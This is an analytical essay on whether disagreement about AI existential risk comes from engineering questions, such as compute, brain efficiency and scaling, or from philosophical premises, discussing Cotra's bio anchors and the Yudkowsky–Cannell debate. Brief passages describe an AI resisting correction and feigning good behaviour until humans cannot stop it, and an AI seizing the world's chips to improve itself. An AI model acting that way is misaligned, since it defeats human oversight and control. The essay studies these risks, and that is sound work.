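# Whether disagreement over AI risk comes from engineering questions or from philosophical premises

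## The two explanations and how they can be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who have thought about it for years put very different probabilities on it. The safety researcher Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, is baffled that reasonable people arrive at figures of 50% or lower. Other equally well-informed people would say less than 1%. When a study in 2023 brought sceptics and worried experts together, the typical estimates of the two groups differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Expertise does not close the gap, since even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk, as Field (2025) points out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

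According to the engineering explanation, people disagree about AI risk mainly because they disagree about computing power, efficiency and how far present methods will go. According to the premises explanation, they disagree mainly because they reason differently about the world before considering any evidence about AI. If the disagreement is about engineering, it should shrink as engineers build the machines and measure them, but if it is about premises, it could remain largely unchanged after years of evidence.

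Some of the spread in probability estimates may come from different definitions of doom. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone, and they consider the next few thousand years. They also make the often neglected point that a stricter definition of doom has a lower probability. Two people who agree about what is likely to happen can therefore report different numbers.

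### The case for engineering

Training an AI model means running a huge number of arithmetic operations over data. Researchers call the total the model's training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). One method has higher algorithmic efficiency than another if it needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods.

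*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) gives the bluntest version of the engineering explanation. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects AI to "foom", or go from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and graphics processors, finds the arguments for this more philosophical than technical, and thinks the valid ones are mostly about efficiency. A jump of that size needs many orders of magnitude more hardware, better hardware or better software in a very short time, and he sees little room for such gains in any of the three. His argument leaves uncertain how much compute it takes to surpass humans, and on this account he and Yudkowsky disagree about that quantity.

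Byrnes, who is at the other end of the range of estimates, also attributes the disagreement to engineering. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), safety and governance see large language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees and expects a different, brain-like kind of algorithm that needs frighteningly little compute, which he says is largely why he is pessimistic about a sudden takeover. The engineering explanation has more support when both an optimist and a pessimist give it than when only one does, though each is describing his own disagreement from his own point of view.

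*What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, gives a more general version, tracing disputes that look like clashes of values to unstated assumptions about facts. Opponents of regulation tend to think AI won't be that big a deal, while supporters of regulation expect a massive impact soon. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen's best guess was that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. People whose forecasts differ that much would favor different policies even if they shared all their values and reasoned by the same rules.

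That is a strong argument for facts, but a weaker one for engineering facts in particular. In an earlier post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell breaks Yudkowsky's argument into four assumptions. Three concern the inefficiency of the brain and the room for improvement. The fourth is that AI minds will be alien to ours, and Cannell grants that if this one is completely wrong, doom is not the default outcome, whatever the efficiency numbers are. Commenters under the post objected that a superintelligence could make up for inefficient hardware by using a great deal of it, in a brain the size of a factory. If they are right, the danger would remain even if Cannell is right about the brain.

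People who doubt that scaling will work don't always give low estimates of risk either. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Many people find that reassuring, but Byrnes, who agrees with the 76%, is far more frightened than most of his colleagues because of what he expects to come instead. A defender of the engineering explanation can reply that the disagreement is now about how soon a successor will arrive and how cheap it will be. That is a fair reply, but it means that whether scaling will work was never the crux, the question whose answer would change what someone believes about the risk. Byrnes and a relaxed sceptic agree on the answer and draw opposite conclusions from it.

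### The case for premises

The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* (2026) points out that nobody has seen a superintelligence. It argues that evidence about present systems "underdetermines the conclusion", so people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or tribal loyalty. The institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, describes the debate over existential risk as a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty. One side sees an irreversible danger and wants to act before it arrives. The other considers detailed doom scenarios overconfident and would rather let courts, standards bodies and trial and error deal with harms as they appear.

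Much of this depends on which reference class someone chooses, meaning the set of past cases they use as a guide to a new one. People who compare AI to electricity and the internet see a long record of alarm followed by adjustment, while those who compare it to encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one see a much worse record. No experiment on a language model shows which comparison is right.

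*Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) gives a small example of this, in which people drew different conclusions from the same data. The evaluation group METR published a chart showing a steep rise in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human needs for them. Some viewers extended the line and predicted that AI would complete tasks that take a human a month by 2030. Others noticed that the systems succeeded only half the time, on isolated software and reasoning problems, and concluded that they could learn very little from the chart. Toner, an AI policy researcher, found some truth in both readings.

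Similar reports come from inside the field. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes the relative inaction of machine-learning researchers less to confident beliefs about AI than to an implicit assumption that things will go well and nobody needs to change course without overwhelming evidence. A forum essay, *Philosophical differences*, compares the worried person to someone who has discovered a terrorist sleeper cell and is most baffled by neighbours who accept the evidence but stay calm because the cell has no attack planned for this week. Both pieces come from the worried side, and an account from the people they describe would be useful.

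The pessimists' argument also depends heavily on two theoretical claims. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring better goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Together, they suggest that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals has reason to resist correction and to behave well until humans can no longer stop it. Whether people worry before any system misbehaves depends on whether they trust a long chain of reasoning whose intermediate steps have not been tested.

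But the example also shows the limits of the premises explanation. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute accepts that, in theory, intelligence implies no particular goals, but he thinks this point misleads people about the systems companies actually build. To predict text in which people praise and condemn things, a model has to represent what they praise and condemn, so it contains some of the structure of human values before anyone tries to add it. MIRI thinks current techniques come nowhere near specifying the right goal. Although this dispute sounds philosophical, it is empirical because it concerns what training does to a network.

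The institute also says that people with precautionary instincts tend to accept orthogonality, and that those who think only living things can be conscious tend to doubt scaling. It attributes both correlations to temperament. That may be right, but the essay contains no data on the point, and a shared factual belief would produce the same pattern. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has reason to want precautions and to take arguments about its goals seriously, whatever their temperament.

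### Disagreements that argument cannot settle

Philosophers call the extreme case "deep disagreement". *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) begins with a couple arguing about the order of their errands. He wants to pick up the fish last, and she wants to pick up the ice cream last so that it doesn't melt. They can argue because they agree on nearly everything else, including where the local roads go and that stinking fish is unpleasant. They also share ways of settling a dispute. If two people disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit last year, for example, they look it up, and neither questions the record book.

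Fogelin claims that without that background, argument is impossible, not just unpersuasive. A deep disagreement arises from a clash between framework propositions, the commitments that people reason from but seldom reason about. It persists after both sides have corrected every ordinary mistake, and appeals to fact do not resolve it. His main example is affirmative action quotas. The two sides might accept all the same history and statistics and still disagree, because one holds that only individuals have moral claims and the other that groups have them too. On his account, a disagreement can be heated and stubborn without being deep, and he did not think deep disagreements were common.

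Other philosophers have argued against this pessimism. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that reason can settle even disagreements about fundamental principles, though the resolution may be that both sides ought to suspend judgement. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, says Fogelin can be read as claiming either that framework principles are by their nature beyond argument or that the parties merely lack common ground. Feldman's reply addresses only the first reading. The second is more useful for AI risk, because people can build common ground.

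In the AI debate, the claim most likely to be a framework proposition is about who bears the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues analyse stories in which humanity survives, partly because this requires sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. The machine-learning researchers in *Four mindset disagreements* put the burden on the people predicting disaster. It is hard to name a measurement that would settle which side should bear it.

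Nobody can yet tell whether the wider dispute is deep in Fogelin's sense. His test requires people who still disagree after agreeing on the facts, and the parties here are nowhere near agreeing on the facts. There may also never be a track record to check. Cannell concedes that nobody could observe the pessimists' central prediction coming true, because no one would be left.

### Four kinds of question

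Neither explanation covers everything that people argue about. Some disputes are about efficiency and scaling, such as how much compute human-level ability needs and how much improved methods can achieve with a given stock of chips. Others are also empirical but have little to do with chips, such as what goals training produces, whether anyone would notice a dangerous system in time, and whether governments and companies would cooperate. People also disagree about how to reason, including which reference class to use, how far to trust a long theoretical argument, and who bears the burden of proof. Finally, they disagree about values, such as how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for great benefits.

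The engineering explanation covers only efficiency and scaling, and the premises explanation covers how to reason. Values are a related but separate matter, though Fogelin himself noted that differences in preference can also produce deep disagreement. Neither explanation covers the goals of trained systems or the response of society, and these are large omissions. Of the four routes by which Cappelen and colleagues think humanity might survive, only one, a scientific barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, belongs to engineering in the narrow sense. The others are a worldwide ban, AI systems whose goals leave humanity alone, and oversight good enough to detect and disable dangerous systems.

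Informal lists of the disputes show the same mixture. The forum post *Does the following seem like a reasonable brief summary* lists nine key disagreements as questions and stars six, including "How far away is it?", as at least partly matters of social science or economics. Second Thoughts proposes five questions, two of them about international cooperation and the balance of power, and says that a third, whether AIs should have rights, may never be resolvable as a question of fact. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a long wiki page, covers topics from the cost of training to whether a race between developers can be avoided. It also includes a complaint that the arguments keep returning to a few examples, such as humans and chimpanzees, and often rest on intuition.

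A finding that engineering questions explain little of the gap would not show that philosophical premises explain the rest, because different views about what goals training produces might explain it.

### An invented example

To estimate how much of a gap between risk estimates comes from each source, we can split the risk into two probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues base their analysis on the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The probability of catastrophe from powerful AI is then the probability that AI becomes extremely powerful multiplied by the probability that it destroys humanity if it does. The second probability is a conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event happens.

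Person A gives powerful AI a 90% chance and puts catastrophe, given powerful AI, at 20%. Person B says 30% and 1%. Then

A: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, or 18%

B: 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003, or 0.3%

The gap between A's and B's estimates is 17.7 percentage points. How much of it comes from the capability forecast depends on the order in which B's numbers are replaced with A's, one at a time. Replacing the capability forecast first, from 30% to 90%, raises B's estimate from 0.3% to 0.9%. That increase of 0.6 points is about 3% of the gap. Replacing the conditional forecast first raises B's estimate from 0.3% to 6%, and replacing the capability forecast then adds 12 points, about 68% of the gap.

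Comparing the estimates as a ratio gives the same shares whichever factor is considered first. A's estimate is 60 times B's, with capability contributing a factor of 3 and the conditional forecast a factor of 20. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so capability accounts for log 3 ÷ log 60, or about 27%, of the gap on a log scale.

| Measure | Path from B's estimate to A's | Share from capability | Share from conditional forecast |
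|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, capability first | 0.3% → 0.9% → 18% | 3% | 97% |
| Percentage points, capability second | 0.3% → 6% → 18% | 68% | 32% |
| Ratio, either order | × 3 and × 20 | 27% | 73% |

The order matters in practice because the evidence could lead both people to accept either A's or B's estimate of the chance of powerful AI. If A was right and they settle on 90%, their estimates of the risk become 18% and 0.9%, and almost the whole gap in percentage points remains. If B was right and they settle on 30%, their estimates become 6% and 0.3%, and about two thirds of the gap disappears. In both cases, A's estimate is twenty times B's. Percentage points suit a decision about how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Ratios are better for comparing how differently two people judge the same danger. A claim that engineering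 is the "main source" of disagreement means nothing until whoever makes it has stated the measure and, for percentage points, the order.

The example also oversimplifies by equating capability with engineering. B may have arrived at 30% by considering how often people have oversold new technologies, which is a choice of reference class. Engineering can affect the conditional forecast too. Cannell thinks a sudden takeoff is improbable but agrees that it would be the most dangerous kind, because humanity would get only one attempt and could not learn from failure. Someone may give a low conditional forecast solely because they expect a slow takeoff.

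### What each explanation predicts

One test is to describe an AI system in detail, including how quickly it arrived and how much hardware it runs on, and ask two people who disagree about AI risk to suppose that it exists. If the engineering explanation is right, their forecasts of the risk from that system should be close, because the description settles the engineering questions they disagreed about. People who change their minds about scaling should also change their minds about catastrophe in the same period.

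If the premises explanation is right, B can accept every detail of the machine and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The two sides' forecasts of what AI will be able to do might converge for years while their forecasts of catastrophe do not change, and each side would keep interpreting new results as support for its existing view. Changes in one person's forecasts over time are better evidence than comparisons between people, because people drawn to AI safety work may have started with high forecasts of both capability and risk.

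If A and B agreed on capabilities and their forecasts still differed, that wouldn't establish the premises explanation, because they could be assuming different goals for the AI or different government responses. To rule that out, someone would have to ask both for forecasts that assume training had produced a particular set of goals and governments had responded in a particular way, then see how much of the factor of twenty remained.

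## How much computing power a human-level mind needs

The human brain is the only known general intelligence, so estimates of how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) would need usually start with how much the brain uses. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that this approach has never worked and never will. His main target is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research. He also remarks that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell, the engineer who thinks a sudden takeoff unlikely, objected to this remark, and a second dispute followed about how much better than a brain a machine could be.

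### From a brain to a date

Cotra compared the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, with the compute that the best-funded project could afford, which was rising every year. Her forecast is for the year in which the affordable compute reaches the amount needed.

To estimate how much computing power training would take, she turned to the brain, whose computation nobody can measure directly. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations researchers understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later estimated 2 × 10¹⁶. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, counts about 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second and thinks a graphics chip might need 10¹⁶ operations to match them. The highest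 of these figures is 2,000 times the lowest.

A brain-sized network needs computing power for training as well as for running. Yudkowsky gives Cotra's figures as 10¹⁶ operations a second for the network and 10¹³ training updates. The total depends on how long the network must run before anyone can judge its performance. If this takes a second, training requires 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations, and if it takes an hour, 3,600 times as many. Cotra called such biological comparisons "anchors", and her others included the computation a human brain does while growing up and the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history.

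| What training has to match | Rough total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human upbringing, about 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁵ |
| Brain-sized network, one second per update | 10²⁹ |
| Brain-sized network, one hour per update | 4 × 10³² |
| Brain-sized network, one year per update | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴⁵ |

The first four totals come from multiplying the round figures above. The last is from the blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, which produced a probability distribution over the compute required.

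She then projected chip prices, companies' willingness to spend, and improvements in algorithms. Multiplying these together gives "effective compute", the amount of hardware adjusted for how well programmers can use it. Alexander's earlier review of the report, *Biological Anchors*, gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects the anchors

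Yudkowsky thinks even a perfect estimate of the brain's computation would be the wrong basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. In his view, that depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these is easy to graph. The hardware requirement falls as knowledge grows, so at some point the available hardware will be enough, but nobody can chart how the requirement falls. The brain is a single data point on what evolution needed, using methods quite unlike ours.

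His best illustration is electric power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everybody knows chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He argues that AGI and the brain will also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computing power only seems reasonable because we don't know how either of them uses it.

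Yudkowsky also groups Cotra's forecast with earlier ones that he considers failures. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach his 10¹³ operations a second around 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Around 2006 somebody on the internet estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was far off. Each forecaster corrected the previous one's mistake by choosing a different biological quantity. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that Cotra's date was thirty years away, because the writer Charles Platt had observed decades earlier that forecasts always put AI thirty years away.

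Part of the objection can be tested. Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every two or three years. Yudkowsky reads this as implying that programmers with 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players a decade later, if they had 8 to 16 times its compute. He doubts this because deeper networks didn't work in 2006, so extra compute would not have helped. A new method can make a task possible that no affordable amount of hardware would have made possible before, and a steady halving doesn't account for that.

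Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the forecast's purpose. Cotra had not assumed that people would build AGI with the methods of 2020. Karnofsky argued that her calculation gives something like an upper bound, because by the time anyone can afford the brute-force route, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had already argued that such a bound holds only if the brute-force route would work at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't. Karnofsky thought that something close to it probably would. This is a disagreement about scaling, which is consistent with the engineering explanation.

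Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagree about the burden of proof. Karnofsky's median was around 2060, partly because he moves his forecasts later to allow for a general burden of proof on anyone predicting something so strange. Yudkowsky refuses to make that adjustment. He invents a character, Humbali, who insists that anybody unsure of a short forecast should shift it toward 2050 out of humility. (Yudkowsky notes that Open Philanthropy itself doesn't argue this way.) He answers that humility could equally recommend a median 50,000 years from now, which would mean being about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and that isn't humble. Being unsure doesn't favour any particular date unless one has already chosen a forecast to fall back on.

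People also disagree about what Moravec predicted. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay quoted passages in which Moravec expected human-level hardware in a $10 million supercomputer by 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and one cited a page that puts human equivalence forty years after 1988. If that reading is right, he forecast AI for 2028, which may prove to be one of the best long-range technology forecasts. Karnofsky was impressed even by the version Yudkowsky criticises, because in 1988 most people thought human-level AI was too far off to think about.

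A comparison of chess programs from the same comments shows that whether hardware or software looks more important can depend on the question. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's compute spending. With modern hardware and the old software, the saving would have been far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks much more important by this measure. But software looks more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs could not reach it on any realistic amount of hardware. Carl Shulman, who defended Cotra's emphasis on compute, pointed out that compute had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few factors of ten. Others answered that even a constant number of researchers can keep inventing new algorithms.

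### What became of the forecast

Cotra's method has held up rather well, but her forecast date has not. Few people who expect present methods to lead to AGI would now put it in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. When John Crox checked the forecast in 2025 against data from the research group Epoch, he found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Spending and chip prices had gone roughly as expected, but algorithms had improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on the algorithmic estimate.

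Because growth compounds, such an error in the annual rate can shift the forecast by a decade or more. Alexander estimates that AGI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that would take 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take less than 12. The full model is more complicated, and Cotra's median was a decade later than this calculation suggests. But when Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, he got a date of 2030.

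That corrected date is still a forecast. The record so far has tested how fast effective compute grows, but not whether twelve orders of magnitude is the right distance. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a weakness in that figure that most readers seem to have missed, and his point is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's complaint. Cotra estimated that AI methods were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on how other human inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they reveal very little about the state of machine learning in 2020.

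Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander thinks none has arrived. The nearest candidate is the shift around 2024 toward letting models compute for longer before they answer, which Alexander considers too small to count. Yudkowsky also guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at roughly what GPT-4 would be able to do. Later systems have gone well beyond GPT-4, but companies changed the training as well as the scale, so this doesn't cleanly test his guess about the exact GPT design. He also said AGI would probably come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or someone would replace it, and so far that looks right. Some of the best criticism came from people who engaged with the model on its own terms. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate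 calculation rested on one or two guessed numbers, including the one for algorithmic progress.

The new data closed most of the gap in dates and gave anyone who accepted Cotra's method in 2020 a good reason to shorten their timeline. The argument about method continued, however, which suggests the dispute isn't purely about engineering. Alexander finds the episode encouraging for forecasters, since fixing two inputs would have produced a prescient result. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook can point out that nobody knew in 2020 which inputs to fix, and that the published 50% date was about twenty years later than the one the same model gives now. Both descriptions are fair. Which matters more depends on what someone expects a forecast to do, and further measurements of compute won't settle that.

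The dispute also matters less for existential risk than its length suggests. Cotra gave transformative AI almost an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, so someone certain it would arrive by then would give a probability only about 1.25 times hers. If both thought such AI equally likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrived, their estimates of catastrophe this century would differ by about a quarter, while the estimates that need explaining differ by a factor of a hundred. Timing could still have a larger effect, because an early arrival would leave less time to learn how to control such systems and could therefore make catastrophe more likely.

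### Cannell's four targets

Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. In a 2022 post on brain efficiency, Cannell argued that the brain is on a Pareto frontier, meaning that no conventional design could improve its speed, energy use or memory without making one of the others worse. A year later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he used this to argue against the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky expects from an AI that rewrites itself.

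The first of the four claims Cannell disputes is that the brain is poor hardware, and the second is that it runs poor software. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky sees the mind as a set of special-purpose tricks that evolution threw together and that a competent programmer could greatly improve. Cannell instead sees it as one general learning method that needs an enormous amount of compute. He describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with about ten times the training, with a factor of roughly three from its size and another three from a longer childhood, and he thinks that was enough to produce language. Because evolution found this kind of learning repeatedly and AI researchers then found it again, he concludes that there is probably no nearby design that is many orders of magnitude better.

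The success of large language models supports Cannell's claim that a general method plus compute works, but it can't show that nothing works better. His own estimates leave some room for improvement. By the age of thirty a person has processed perhaps 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and he thinks GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand lifetimes' worth. He replies that the same compute can instead train a much larger model on a single lifetime of data. Nobody has shown that this works at full scale. If someone does, the result might be the sort of brain-like algorithm that Byrnes fears.

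Third, Cannell disputes how much hardware could improve on the brain. Chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation, yet the brain still uses energy more efficiently than their chips. He would not expect this if the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be. Yudkowsky looks to molecular machines for better hardware, but Cannell answers that living cells are already molecular machines, which copy DNA and move matter using close to the minimum possible energy. Fourth, Cannell argues that AI minds will not be alien, because companies train them on human writing.

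### The energy cost of a synapse

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. For a brain at body temperature, using 20 watts to perform 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, the calculation is

Minimum per bit: (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Brain per operation: 20 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

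Ratio: about 7 million

The ratio depends on the estimate of how much the brain computes. Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations a second would make it 700 million. Yudkowsky puts it at half a million and treats the excess as waste. To fire again, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane along each stretch of fibre. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient but has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve. Brains have had far less time, and general intelligence less still.

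Cannell says this compares the wrong things, because a synapse multiplies signals rather than erasing bits. It multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to thousands of others, all in analogue form, with continuously varying quantities. The result then has to travel along a wire. By his figures, cutting the brain's energy use by six orders of magnitude would leave about one electronvolt for each multiplication. That is only about fifty times the minimum for erasing a single bit, and he thinks no conventional machine could do this reliably with so little energy.

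To illustrate with invented numbers how the gap could close, suppose that erasing a bit reliably takes 50 times the Landauer minimum, that a multiplication takes as much energy as 1,000 such erasures, and that wiring uses nine tenths of the total. A synaptic operation then needs 50 × 1,000 × 10, or 500,000 times the minimum, and the brain uses about 14 times as much energy as necessary instead of 7 million times. Each assumption can be disputed. Someone who thinks a synapse does the work of only ten bit erasures, or that better wires would use almost no energy, would estimate much more waste.

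The choice of limit also matters, because Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, one that could run every step backwards, erases nothing and in principle has no such minimum. A critic, DaemonicSigil, replied to Cannell in a post called *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, and Cannell accepts the title as a claim about hypothetical reversible computers. He doubts anyone will build a useful one soon, because all the research he knows of implies heavy penalties in size, error correction or exotic materials. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that Yudkowsky is wrong if he meant that a practical machine could outperform the brain by a factor of a million, and that if he meant reversible computers, the point has no bearing on how much an AI could soon improve itself.

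Yudkowsky has other reasons for thinking the brain can be beaten. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so any quick mental act has to finish in about a hundred steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, and a fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, while the reverse is often impossible. Cannell answers that a chip working strictly one step at a time leaves nearly all of its 100 billion transistors idle, which is why AI runs on graphics processors that do many things at once. Working in parallel gets the most arithmetic out of a chip, but some tasks might still need much less arithmetic when done as a long chain of steps.

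### The prize contest

In 2023 a supporter of Cannell's position organised a contest to check it. The contest drew more than a hundred detailed technical comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) names four winners: Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, a commenter called spxtr, and Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI. Each received $150, and Cannell paid part of the prize money.

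The winners' most damaging objection was to Cannell's model of wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next. Each copy uses at least the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Byrnes pointed out that on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so neighbouring stretches never hold different bits and no bit has to be erased.

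Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that uses less energy than Cannell's theoretical minimum, and another entrant found one. Over 100 metres, a commercial coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is roughly 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit for each millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. A coaxial cable is far too thick to wire up a brain or a chip, so the example leaves open whether a compact machine could do as well. But it does show that the energy loss comes from engineering constraints, not from a law of physics as Cannell had claimed.

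The philosopher Joe Carlsmith surveyed ways of estimating how much computing power would match the brain. One method estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform its tasks. As a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* notes, Carlsmith was careful to say that this is what a simulation would need. It doesn't measure how much computation the brain performs, so it can't by itself show how efficiently the brain computes.

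The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, ended up "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman, and he judged entries on whether they brought new technical arguments, not on what they implied about doom. The contest is therefore weak evidence about who was right overall. It is better evidence that technical work can change minds in such disputes, since people proposed a test and did the calculations, and at least one person revised his view of the physics, even though the question had been tied to AI doom.

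### Building a bigger machine

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would not limit how intelligent a machine could be, because a data centre can be much larger than a skull. Commenters under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made this point by proposing a factory-sized brain. Another commenter compared the brain to a bird, which may fly more miles per calorie than a jet but can't carry passengers or fly as fast. The cost of electricity is no great obstacle either. A machine that used a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, less than almost any skilled worker earns.

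Cannell agrees with most of this. He doesn't think energy will hold back the first AGI much, and he calculates that a one-gigawatt power station could eventually run 100 million artificial minds at the brain's 10 watts each. But he argues that because new chips take months or years to make, an AI improving itself within a week would have to use existing chips.

He estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI processors, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations and each step beyond that takes ten times more, an AI that seized every chip on Earth would not finish the first step in a week. If human level takes only 10²⁴, it might finish three. He thinks both cases unlikely, since the AI would also need the money or hacking skill to get the chips, a large lead over everyone else's designs, and a way to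 train efficiently across machines scattered around the world.

That is a good argument about 2023, but it weakens as the stock of chips grows. With ten times as many chips, the first step takes about a day even on the less favourable assumption. Cannell expected this and replied that each year of ordinary progress also gives humanity better AI of its own, so a newcomer would face stronger competition. The argument also assumes that every improvement requires a full training run that uses more computing power than the last. This limit would not apply to an AI that found a way to learn with much less computing power, so the calculation depends on Cannell's claim about software, for which he has the least evidence.

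### GPT-4 as a yardstick

Cannell made one prediction that can be checked against later events. Based on a childhood of about thirty years, he estimated that human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that superintelligence would take far more. He put GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, within that range, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in real compute that Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the largest training runs three years later would use nearly fifty times as much, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the top of Cannell's range. Yet Alexander wrote in 2026 that nobody had invented AGI.

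If the prediction was that this much compute would be enough, the figure looks too low. Cannell has two defenses. He said that a run of that size could produce a mind or a weather simulation depending on the architecture, so the compute is necessary but not sufficient. He also said that memory operations matter as well as arithmetic. A growing brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ of them, and GPT-4's training performed perhaps 10²², so GPT-4 fell short on that measure by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Both points were in his posts from the start, but together they make the prediction hard to refute.

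Cannell's estimate still compares well with Cotra's, which is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, or 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. Even after allowing for the improvement in algorithms between 2020 and 2023, the top of Cannell's range is tens of millions of times lower. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would by 2026 have passed Cannell's estimate and covered about half the orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Cotra's. The best systems of 2026 can do much that GPT-4 could not, which suggests that the requirement lies between the two estimates, probably much nearer to Cannell's.

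### The danger that remains

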